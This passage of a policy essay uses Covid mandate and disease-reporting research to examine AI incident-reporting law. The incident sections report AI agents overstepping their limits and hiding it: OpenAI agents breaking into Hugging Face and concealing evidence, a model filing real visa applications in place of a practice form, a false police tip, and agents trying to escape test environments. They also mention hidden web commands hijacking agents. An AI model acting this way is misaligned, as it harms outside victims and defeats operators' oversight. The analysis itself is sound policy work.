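Germany's result changes over a longer period. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, by Oliu-Barton and colleagues, follows first doses until the end of 2021. It estimates that certificates raised the share of people with at least one dose by 13.0 percentage points in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany. The German effect became significant only in late November, when the government extended certificates to workplaces, weeks after the period Mills and Rüttenauer studied.

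*Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* compares eight countries and finds that certificates increased vaccination in every country studied that used them. Outright mandates had less consistent results. After mandates for all or part of the population, vaccination rose temporarily in Italy but kept falling in Austria. The analysis did not account for changes in the number of doses people needed, so the fall in Austria does not show that the mandate put people off.

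Neilson and Kembio studied nine American cities that required proof of vaccination for indoor venues and found no increase in vaccination, according to Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates*. Many residents were already vaccinated, and those who refused could go to restaurants in nearby towns. New Zealand's mandates for health, education and prison staff also had little effect on uptake, because most of these workers were already vaccinated. But unvaccinated health workers lost jobs and income. A late mandate can therefore achieve little and still seriously harm the people who refuse.

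### Crowding out and reactance

Crowding out, in which compulsion weakens an existing willingness to act, can affect the public as well as firms. Someone who wears a mask to protect others may come to see wearing it as mere obedience once the law requires it, and take it off when nobody is checking. One cause is reactance, the anger people feel when someone takes away a freedom. People may also take compulsion as a sign that officials do not trust them, and so trust officials less. Conditional cooperation works in the opposite direction, since people who fear that others will cheat may welcome enforcement.

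*Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) tested which of these effects was stronger. In April and May 2020, Schmelz surveyed 4,799 people in Germany about five measures: a contact-tracing app, vaccination, limits on contacts, limits on travel, and masks. Respondents rated how far they agreed with following each measure themselves if the government strongly recommended it, and again if the government required it and checked compliance.

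Compulsion lowered average agreement for the app, vaccination and limits on contacts, and made no clear difference for masks and travel. The drop was largest for the app. Thirty-six per cent fully agreed to use it voluntarily, but only 18 per cent if the government required it, and the share who completely disagreed rose from 22 to 41 per cent. People reacted differently to compulsion even where the average did not clearly change. For masks, 28 per cent of respondents were more willing under compulsion, and a similar share were less willing.

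People who distrusted the government reacted worse to compulsion. More surprisingly, people who trusted their fellow citizens did too. Schmelz suggests that they expected others to do the right thing without being forced, and took enforcement as a sign that the government disagreed. People who had grown up in communist East Germany minded compulsion less, especially if they were old enough to have lived under it for at least 20 years.

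Support for compulsory vaccination then fell as the epidemic grew worse. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, questioned 2,653 of the same people again in October and November 2020, when daily infections were about 15 times higher than in the spring. The share who fully agreed to compulsory vaccination had dropped from 44 to 28 per cent, while about two-thirds were still willing to be vaccinated voluntarily. The fall was steeper among people who had lost trust in public institutions, though average trust remained high.

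These figures give a rough estimate of how much enforcement would make up for lost willingness. In the autumn, 67 per cent mostly or fully agreed to voluntary vaccination and 42 per cent to compulsory vaccination. Suppose, as a worst case, that everyone who did not agree to compulsory vaccination would refuse it unless officials checked on them. To match the voluntary result, officials would need to bring in 25 of the remaining 58 per cent, or about 43 per cent of the unwilling. In practice many people obey a law they dislike, so the true requirement would be lower. But crowding out matters most where officials can check very little, because enforcement can then make up for less of the lost willingness.

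Compulsion may also weaken the example that people set for one another. When someone chooses to be vaccinated, their neighbours learn that they think the vaccine is safe, but the neighbours learn much less if the person had no choice. Schmelz and Bowles built a model in which this difference can determine whether voluntary vaccination spreads far enough to end an epidemic. They assumed that compulsion weakens the example and did not measure whether it does.

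### Temporary and lasting opposition

Much of the opposition to vaccination was temporary. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, added a third round of questions in May 2021 and followed 2,018 people through all three. Only 3.3 per cent opposed voluntary vaccination every time, compared with 16.5 per cent for compulsory vaccination. Three-quarters of the people who always opposed compulsion were willing in at least one round to be vaccinated voluntarily. An early mandate might have turned some of their temporary doubts into lasting opposition.

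Careless answers could make opinions look more changeable than they were. Schmelz and Bowles therefore calculated the true share of firm opponents on the assumption that nobody had changed their mind and every inconsistency came from random answers. In that extreme case, the share would be about 6 per cent for voluntary vaccination and 30 per cent for compulsory vaccination, so the gap between the two would remain.

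The harm done by compulsion also depended on its timing. By late July 2021, 73 per cent of German adults had received at least one dose. Judging by the May answers, a mandate at that point would have made about as many undecided people willing to be vaccinated as it made opposed, and most existing opponents would have stayed opposed. Crowding out is a smaller danger once willing people have been vaccinated, because few of the unvaccinated have any willingness to lose. It could still affect whether vaccinated people return for a booster.

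### Effects on other voluntary measures

Reactance can also reduce cooperation with measures that remain voluntary. For *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination* (2016), Betsch and Böhm had 297 people play an online game with two vaccination decisions and rewards that depended on their choices. The first vaccination was compulsory for 144 randomly chosen players and voluntary for the other 153. The second was voluntary for everyone. Among players who already had a fairly negative view of vaccination, compulsion caused anger and reduced uptake of the second vaccine by 39 per cent.

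Random assignment makes this good evidence that compulsion caused the fall, at least in the game. But the sample was small, the effect arose mainly among sceptics, and a decision in a game carries no medical risk. In another experiment, a mandate for a hypothetical children's vaccine made no difference to American parents' intentions. By contrast, *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that anger at Covid mandates could make people less willing to have a flu vaccine or follow other Covid precautions. It drew on surveys and experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States.

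An AI regulator could face the same problem. A developer that resents a compulsory audit might pass it but stop voluntarily sharing safety research with officials. Nobody has tested this on AI companies, and they may care more about long-term relations with officials than players in an online game do.

### What people said and what they did

Before the certificates were introduced, some surveys suggested that they would make some people less likely to get vaccinated, but vaccination rose in most of the countries that Mills and Rüttenauer studied. In a Dutch survey covered by the review *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, however, the share willing to accept a vaccine was 22 percentage points higher if the government introduced certificates. Twelve of the 16 studies in the review linked certificates to greater uptake or willingness.

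Part of the explanation is that the German surveys asked people whether they felt comfortable with a measure, not whether they would obey it. Schmelz chose this question because people often follow laws they resent. A man who gets vaccinated so that he can go to a football match adds to the vaccination figures, but he may still tell the survey that he opposes the measure. Both results are correct, and a government that looks only at vaccination will miss his resentment.

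The surveys predicted voluntary behaviour well. In the 2020 survey, 36 per cent fully agreed to use a voluntary tracing app, and within six weeks of its launch about 37 per cent of people with suitable phones had downloaded it. In May 2021, 73 per cent favoured voluntary vaccination or had already had both doses, and by late July the same share of adults had received at least one dose. This supports only the answers about voluntary measures, because Germany had not made the app or vaccination compulsory for the general public, so no one could compare the answers about compulsion with actual behaviour under it.

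### The Cummings effect

On 22 May 2020 two British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, a senior aide to the prime minister, had travelled 420 kilometres to a family estate during lockdown with his child and his wife, who was thought to have Covid-19. Other officials who had broken the rules had apologised and resigned, but Cummings did neither, and the government defended him.

Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, in *The Cummings effect* (2020), measured the public's response using 220,755 survey answers from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales. Respondents in England rated their confidence in the central government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7, and those in Scotland and Wales did the same for their devolved governments. Confidence in England fell from 22 May, and fell fastest around the day Cummings defended himself on television. Scotland and Wales had no comparable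 fall.

News about the virus is unlikely to have caused the fall, since it would have affected Scotland and Wales as well as England. Fancourt and colleagues also checked confidence in the health service and in supplies of food and medicine. Neither fell, so people in England had not become more pessimistic about everything. The government's earlier decision to begin easing the lockdown had also reduced confidence, but confidence had been steady for about two weeks when the story broke.

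The study is less convincing about compliance with the guidelines. Compliance was already declining in all three nations, and it declined faster in England over the next three weeks. But England was also easing its lockdown sooner, which could have made people there less careful whether or not they had heard of Cummings. Compliance also does not always depend on trust. *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* notes that early surveys linked compliance with trust, but in some cases with mistrust.

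An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) suggested that the episode was a "last straw", because trust was already lower in England. The expert also thought that not penalizing Cummings fed a belief that officials lived under a different law. If so, an apology and resignation might have limited the damage. The study could not test this, because no similar official in England resigned over a breach during the same weeks.

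In November 2025 the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion about rule-breaking in general. Its chair, Heather Hallett, said that allegations against ministers and advisers had "caused huge distress and undermined the confidence of the public", according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The allegations included gatherings in government offices and Cummings's journey. The inquiry's evidence included the Cummings study, so the two findings are not fully independent.

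A government could lose trust in the same way over AI. If it ordered a model off the market as too dangerous but its own agencies kept using it, developers and users would want to know why it was safe for the agencies. The agencies might have a good reason, such as running the model on a secure system that only vetted staff could reach, but officials would need to explain this before someone else discovered the exception.

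### Unequal policing and an exemption for athletes

The police also enforced lockdowns unevenly. In New York in the spring of 2020, police figures showed that most people who received a summons for breaking distancing rules were Black or Hispanic, a proportion well above their share of the population. In England and Wales, an analysis for the National Police Chiefs' Council found that people from ethnic minorities received lockdown fines at a higher rate than white people.

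These differences are a reason to investigate, but they do not show whether police treated similar cases differently, because nobody counted the violations that police ignored. Officers could have been stricter with some groups, police could have sent more patrols to some neighbourhoods, or crowded housing could have pushed more people outdoors. More patrols would not excuse the disparity if police had no good reason to expect more violations in those neighbourhoods.

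Evidence on how policing affected trust is limited. *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply* analyses an Australian survey about the first eight months of the pandemic. People who thought the police acted fairly trusted the government more, and those who thought the government was heavy-handed trusted it less. These two links were equally strong, but the link between trust and the government's perceived effectiveness was almost three times stronger. Like the earlier surveys on policing, this one found only correlations, so it does not show that fair policing created trust.

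New York City provided a more obvious case of unequal treatment in March 2022. The city required employees of private businesses to be vaccinated, but Mayor Eric Adams exempted athletes and performers. Unvaccinated basketball players could then play in a Brooklyn arena where unvaccinated ushers still could not work. The month before, the city had dismissed some of its own employees for refusing the vaccine.

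Adams's reason was that visiting athletes and performers were already exempt, which put the city's own teams at a disadvantage. That was a real inconsistency, but it concerned competition rather than infection. The usher was no more likely than the player to spread the virus. Adams could have removed the inconsistency by applying the rule to visitors, or by ending it for everyone if the danger had passed. The exemption came after most New Yorkers had been vaccinated, so vaccination figures are little help in measuring its effect, and how much it reduced trust is unknown.

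AI developers could make an argument much like the one for the athletes. A leading American company might ask for an exemption from testing because its foreign rivals do not have to test. The disadvantage could be real, but smaller domestic developers would face it too, and an exemption for the best-known company would leave them worse off.

### Lasting effects on trust

The long-term effects of Covid mandates are harder to establish than the immediate ones. Australia's official inquiry found that mandates had increased vaccine hesitancy and mistrust of government and medical science. Gavi's *We can’t entirely blame COVID vaccine mandates for lower vaccination rates today* accepts that mandates may have contributed, but notes that other coercive policies were in force at the same time. Misinformation and politicians who encourage distrust may also have contributed. A country that had mandates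 but no lockdowns or misinformation would make a good comparison, but there probably isn't one.

The German surveys suggest that dislike of compulsion lasts. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports a fourth round from April 2022, in which dislike was about as common as before, even after two years of compulsory measures. Schmelz and Bowles also think that anger at mandates spread into hostility towards health workers, governments and scientists. That is plausible, but their survey measured attitudes to particular measures and did not track such a spread.

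Carrying out a policy well may build trust. Nakayama (2025) used a natural experiment, which compares groups created by circumstances outside people's control. Receiving a Covid vaccine increased trust in the local governments that ran the vaccination programme but left trust in the central government unchanged. The gain came from receiving the vaccine, not from the policy's announcement. Because this evidence is about a service, it cannot show that a mandate would build trust. It does suggest that the office people deal with directly can gain trust even when the government above it does not.

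### When mandates raised compliance without a measured loss of support

Few studies measured both conduct and support, so often no loss was found because nobody looked for one. Compulsion most clearly raised vaccination in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland. These countries had vaccine available and many unvaccinated people, and their rules covered places people wanted to go. People who refused the vaccine could take a test instead, which may have reduced resentment, though the studies did not compare certificates with and without that option.

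Masks and travel limits are the clearest cases in which compulsion did not reduce average support. Schmelz notes that other people can see whether someone follows these rules, and that everyone has to keep following them. In such cases, people who cooperate only if others do tend to stop unless someone enforces the rule. In the 2022 survey, people who strongly believed that masks and travel limits worked, or who did not feel that the rules restricted their freedom, were more willing to follow them under compulsion than voluntarily. These are correlations, and some people may have decided that a rule was useless because they disliked it.

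A mandate can weaken people's willingness to comply if it comes before most willing people have acted, and it gains little if nearly everyone has already complied. When France announced its certificates, vaccine was widely available but only about 54 per cent of its people had received a first dose, so uptake could still rise a lot. According to a review by the McMaster Health Forum (2024), mandates may harm trust when the public and the government disagree about whether they are necessary. Waiting for voluntary measures to fall short would give a government evidence that a mandate is necessary, but it would be a poor choice if many people could die because of the delay.

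Among AI controls, a duty to test models before release is most like the mask rules, because developers must comply repeatedly and rivals could see whether they had if a regulator published the results. A duty to report incidents is more like the tracing app, which people could defeat by leaving their phones at home, so crowding out would do more damage to incident reporting.

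## Incident reporting: when penalties produce reports and when they suppress them

Developers who must report dangerous failures have to supply evidence that officials, customers or prosecutors could use against them. Penalties can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on what the penalty is for and how likely anyone else is to discover the failure.

### When silence costs less than a report

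Suppose a developer learns that one of its agents has broken into another company's computers. If the developer reports this, it will lose $10 million in fines, legal claims and departing customers. If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless outsiders find out, in which case it loses the same $10 million plus a concealment penalty, K. If the chance of discovery is q, silence costs q × ($10 million + K) on average. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery and no concealment penalty, that is $500,000, a twentieth of the cost of reporting.

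A heavier penalty for the break-in itself gives firms even more reason to stay silent. If it raised the total from $10 million to $20 million, reporting would cost $10 million more, but silence would cost only $500,000 more. A concealment penalty encourages reporting, because only silent firms risk paying it. A safe harbour does too, by making reporting cheaper. The table shows how large the concealment penalty must be for reporting to cost less than silence, with and without a safe harbour that cuts the cost of reporting to $2 million.

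| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed without a safe harbour | Penalty needed with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over $190 million | Over $30 million |
| 25% | Over $30 million | None |
| 50% | Over $10 million | None |

California's maximum of $1 million per violation of SB 53 is too small wherever the table gives a figure.

Forgiving $8 million weakens the incentive to prevent break-ins for a firm that would have reported anyway, but strengthens it for a firm that would have stayed silent. At a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the silent firm expected a break-in to cost it $500,000. With a safe harbour and a concealment penalty just above $30 million, it reports and pays $2 million, four times as much.

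*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours of this kind. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Keeping a deposit is easier than collecting a fine, though officials would still have to find out that a developer had concealed something.

The chance of discovery varies widely between incidents. Some of the organisations whose systems OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into last summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A failure that stays inside the developer's own network is even harder to discover. In the table, raising the chance from 5 to 25 per cent, for example through audits, reduces the necessary penalty by exactly as much as the safe harbour does. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House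 AI task force, seems to have something similar in mind. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying the government is "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work.

A firm can also avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. On 18 July an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company took 72 days to detect it, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and told the police in early October. A fifteen-day deadline that starts on discovery, like California's, would not have covered those 72 days. Such a deadline gives a developer with poor monitoring more time to report than one that watches its agents closely. To close this gap, a law would have to require monitoring and record-keeping as well as reports.

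### Fees for doctors and free tests for patients

Families with an infectious disease in the house once faced much the same choice. If they told the authorities, they might lose their freedom of movement, and those who kept a shop or a dairy might also lose their customers. England's Infectious Disease (Notification) Act of 1889 dealt with this partly by requiring the attending doctor, as well as the head of the household, to notify the local medical officer of diseases such as smallpox, cholera and scarlet fever. The doctor was paid two shillings and sixpence for each private patient and one shilling for each patient seen in a public post. Anyone who failed to notify could be fined up to forty shillings.

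Doctors did not face isolation, so they had less to lose from a report than the family did. But families chose their doctors and could drop one who informed on them, which is why some doctors opposed the duty as a breach of confidence. The fee paid doctors for their time and perhaps for some of that risk. The Act applied automatically only in London at first. Most other districts adopted it by choice before Parliament extended it to the whole country in 1899, which suggests that local officials found it workable.

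An AI law could similarly give a reporting duty to outside evaluators, cloud companies and businesses that deploy a model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for reporting across this whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens to the copies. It also argues that New York's RAISE Act gives some parties an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file. Paying for reports would go further, but it could also attract careless ones, so a regulator might pay only for those it confirmed.

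In New York City, Hermann Biggs of the health department offered doctors free tests of their patients' sputum for tuberculosis, which were more useful to them than a fee. A doctor who wanted a reliable diagnosis sent a sample, and the city learned of the case. From 1894 the city required public institutions to report tuberculosis and asked private doctors to do the same. In 1897 it made reporting compulsory for all doctors. The department kept its register closed to the public and usually left private patients to their own doctors.

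Many doctors still objected because they feared for their patients' privacy, and a patient diagnosed with tuberculosis could lose a job or life insurance. Reporting remained incomplete for years. After the turn of the century, the city also detained some uncooperative patients, mostly poor, on the island where Mary Mallon was later held. Free testing encouraged doctors to report cases, but the risk of detention gave patients, especially poor ones, a reason to avoid doctors. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to the free test would be prompt technical help from government experts in containing a runaway agent.

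### Did named HIV reporting deter testing?

HIV reporting in the United States tested the worry that people will avoid learning something if it must be reported. From the mid-1980s, state after state required doctors and laboratories to report the names of people who tested positive. Opponents predicted that those at greatest risk would stop getting tested, since they could lose a job or a home if their names leaked. By 2008, all fifty states had adopted named reporting.

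In 1998 Allyn Nakashima and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared testing at publicly funded clinics in six states before and after the change. Total testing did not fall significantly below the level earlier trends predicted. Among gay men and people who injected drugs, it fell in some states and rose in others. In surveys, high-risk people who had put off a test more often cited fear of the result than fear of the government having their name.

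Total test numbers can hide a loss of patients, because new patients may replace the people who stay away. When Oregon clinics began offering anonymous tests in the 1980s, demand rose, especially among gay men, so some people evidently cared about being identified. Many states kept anonymous clinics open after they introduced named reporting. On balance, the evidence suggests that named reporting deterred a minority of people from testing, and that the anonymous clinics probably kept that number down.

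The result probably makes AI reporting look easier than it is. Patients had a strong reason to get tested for HIV anyway, particularly once effective treatment arrived in the 1990s. A developer also gains from finding its model's failures, but it can fix them without telling anyone. Some states also made it a crime for people who knew they had HIV to expose others without telling them, which in theory gave people a reason not to get tested. A reporting law that punishes firms only for what they knew would give them the same kind of reason not to look for failures.

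### Why American aviation moved its reports to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting near misses in 1975 and promised limited immunity. Pilots and air traffic controllers distrusted it because the agency asking them to report mistakes could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which knew aviation but had no power to punish anyone in the industry, took over the collection of reports. Its analysts can telephone someone who files a report for details before removing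 the identifying information and sending back a dated slip as proof of filing.

The immunity has limits. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot reported the violation within ten days, did not act deliberately and had no other violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities. The scheme has collected well over a million reports since 1976. It is hard to tell how many crashes it prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades and nobody ran a comparison that could separate the effects.

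American AI policy has not yet separated the agencies that collect incident reports from those that enforce the rules. In October 2026 three federal agencies asked developers to share incidents voluntarily with the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and with the National Security Agency. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, and the National Security Agency is part of the defence department, which is still fighting Anthropic in court. Both have the expertise to understand a report, as NASA did, but developers have less reason to believe that their reports will be kept from enforcers.

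### The Hugging Face break-in and the disclosures that followed

Investigators found that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide the evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the public and to the EU's AI Office.

California did not require a report of the break-in. State officials said it did not meet the threshold in SB 53, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Agents can break into a company without triggering the duty to report because of how the law defines an incident. The definition covers loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, if either results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test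 designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The suit does not contradict the officials' reading, because conduct below a reporting threshold may still break another law. But the state had no right to an early, confidential report, and its lawsuit gives the next developer's lawyers an argument for disclosing less. The suit is weak evidence that candour costs firms money, since Hugging Face had its own records and OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret.

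Other disclosures came slowly. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. A TechRadar article by a security company executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and puts the true number at more than 80. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that companies sometimes came forward only after independent researchers had found the incident. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory ones.

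Some firms had not noticed the incidents, and investigating hundreds of agents takes time, so these delays don't show that firms were hiding incidents to save money. But even well-intentioned firms had no deadline for reporting most of these events.

### The White House task force changes its approach

Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the administration's draft framework for overseeing advanced models contained no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents their models caused before release. On 9 October the new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, described reporting and remedying incidents as a national-security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but did not specify how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company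 that did not report.

The immediate cause was another Anthropic test, in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. None were processed, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, said the group was considering mandatory reporting and added, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). Stan reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules when it met a week after the statement.

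The October statement threatened a penalty of unknown size for concealment. At its next reported meeting, on 12 November, the task force proposed leniency instead. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays Bloomberg's account, in which an unnamed official said agencies should limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. The task force thought older standards might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information.

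Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg says the aim was to get AI companies to report. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, refers to operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, and treats standards for AI developers as a separate topic. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) also describes help for companies affected by attacks if they report voluntarily and in good faith.

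Most of the evidence therefore supports a safe harbour for victims, which is useful because victims' reports make it more likely that a developer's agent's actions will be discovered. It is much less clear that a developer in OpenAI's position in July could rely on the same protection, unless it also counted as a victim.

Advice to federal agencies also leaves state attorneys general and private plaintiffs free to sue. If federal penalties made up only $3 million of the $10 million in the example, forgiving them completely would still leave a reporting cost of $7 million. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the concealment penalty would still have to exceed $130 million. Only legislation could remove the remaining liability. The existing 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December. By mid-November the administration had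 announced no mandatory reporting rule.

### What counts as an incident or a near miss

A reporting duty needs a definition that an engineer can apply quickly. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for developers that test AI agents. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs under these practices when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

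Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa applications fit the definition of a control incident. If the model had found the live form but a safeguard had blocked the submission, the event would probably have been a near miss. Neither a control incident nor a near miss requires harm to anyone outside the developer, which is the main difference from California's threshold.

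The agencies do not count actions that an attacker induces, because they treat such actions as instructed. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the result is not primarily a control incident. The distinction makes sense for studying whether agents disobey their operators, but it makes no difference to a company whose data an agent has stolen. A law that adopted the definition unchanged would therefore miss some serious attacks. It would also miss the flaw that led to Fable's withdrawal, which involved people getting around the model's safeguards.

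Researchers have also defined incidents by their effects. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine safety-critical industries, uses "incident" for events that caused real-world harm and for near misses. If submitting a few incomplete forms harmed nobody, the visa episode was at most a near miss by this definition, but it was a full control incident by NIST's. Two databases using these different definitions could therefore give different totals for the same year, and a developer could look better or worse depending on which one a journalist used.

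Penalties help least with near misses. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, no outsider sees anything, so the chance of discovery (q) is close to zero and even a huge penalty for concealment has little effect. There are also many near misses. A developer that runs a million tests a month and has a near miss in one of every 10,000 would have 100 to report each month. A sensible rule might require a prompt account of the few that came closest to harm and a monthly count of the rest, with both used for learning rather than fines.

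GovAI makes seven recommendations, which the table sets beside the gaps that the events of 2026 exposed.

| GovAI's recommendation | Gap it would address |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | Firms can keep quiet about failures that luck or a safeguard contained |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face attack began in a test, before any release |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | The EU was notified but does not require one |
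| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Victims may not know whose agent attacked them |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators cannot reconstruct an attack without logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Reporting can increase a firm's legal exposure |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | EU rules do not make developers routinely share lessons with rivals |

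The proposal on near misses depends heavily on the one for safe harbours. If a legislature required firms to report near misses but left them fully liable for what they disclosed, it would be asking them to incriminate themselves a great deal, and it would have very little chance of catching those that refused.

### Leniency and equal treatment

A safe harbour can look like favouritism. Suppose two developers' agents break into similar companies and do the same harm. One developer reports the attack within two days and pays a $2 million penalty, while the other hides it and pays $40 million when somebody discovers it. A journalist could fairly ask why one firm paid so much less.

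A lower penalty for developers that report promptly is even-handed if officials announced the rule beforehand and offered the reduction to every developer on the same terms. Prompt reporting is closely connected with the rule's purpose because it lets officials warn other possible victims, while a friendly relationship with the White House has no such connection. The legislature should therefore write the reporting deadline and the percentage reduction into law, and the regulator should publish its reasons for each reduction.

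Discretion also makes the safe harbour less effective. If a developer thinks it has only an even chance of getting the discount, its expected cost of reporting is $6 million instead of $2 million. With a 25 per cent chance of discovery, a certain discount would make reporting cheaper than concealment without a concealment penalty, but an uncertain one would require a penalty of more than $14 million. A company that has quarrelled with the government may think its chances are even lower. The November advice had this weakness because it encouraged agencies to be flexible but didn't bind them.

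The penalty discount for reporting should have limits. The state can waive its own fine, but it has no good reason to cancel a victim's compensation, because the victim did not agree to forgive anyone. The aviation scheme excludes deliberate violations and limits relief to once in five years. Similar rules would stop a firm from repeating the same failure and reporting it each time to avoid the penalty. A five-year limit is probably too strict for developers, which run far more tests than a pilot makes flights, so a legislature might instead limit relief for repeated failures of the same kind.

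Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, has suggested rewarding precautions instead. In the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), he proposes that software makers that take certain basic steps should not be liable for a bad outcome, while those that don't should be. This encourages prevention, but it gives a firm that neglected the basics no reason to report its failures, which may be the ones officials most need to hear about. A regulator could reward both precautions and reporting by reducing penalties most for careful firms that report and less for careless firms that report.

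### Confidentiality and publication

A candid report explains which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. An attacker may also learn from it how to repeat the failure. Firms will therefore write more candidly if their reports stay confidential.

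Secrecy prevents rivals from learning from a failure, as the 1974 crash showed, and from seeing whether the regulator penalises others for the same conduct. It also prevents citizens from checking whether a safe harbour favours particular firms. The White House Accord doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS.

Removing names from reports worked in aviation because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. AI has half a dozen leading developers, so a reader could often identify the firm from the type of model and the date. Anonymity can therefore do more to protect an engineer who reports a problem than to protect the company.

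A regulator can instead decide what each audience needs and when. Victims need to know at once so they can secure their systems. Other developers need the technical lesson within days, without the details that would help an attacker. The public can wait for a summary until the flaw has been repaired, but should then learn the firm's name, the penalty and any discount. Industry-wide totals may be enough for minor near misses, since naming firms would punish those that looked hardest for problems.

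The law can also protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. A court could refuse to admit the report as evidence of fault while letting a victim prove the same facts from server logs or witnesses. An honest report would then do the developer little harm, and the victim could still use any evidence that would have existed without it.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law but requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary each year, beginning in 2027. Because the reporting threshold is high enough to exclude the Hugging Face attack, the summary may contain very few incidents, and readers will not be able to tell whether few incidents happened or many fell outside the law's definition.

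## How to explain a compulsory rule

A regulator that keeps incident reports confidential will sometimes act on evidence the public cannot see. How it explains a decision can affect whether people accept it and whether they believe the regulator next time, and these effects can conflict. In vaccine experiments, being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but more trusting of the health authorities.

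### Publishing, giving reasons and persuading

Publishing a rule tells developers in advance what they must do, as California did when it set a fifteen-day deadline for incident reports. Officials give reasons later, for a single decision, by explaining why the rule covers this developer, what evidence they have and why they chose this remedy. Persuading means trying to make people agree, which a legal notice may fail to do even when its reasons are good. An advertisement may persuade many people but give the developer nothing it could dispute in court.

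Publishing a rule, giving reasons for it, and persuading people to support it have different standards of success. A published rule works if a developer can tell beforehand whether its conduct would break it. Reasons work if the people affected can check and dispute them, even if they still disagree. Persuasion works only if people agree, so officials who judge their announcements by polls are tempted to leave out awkward facts.

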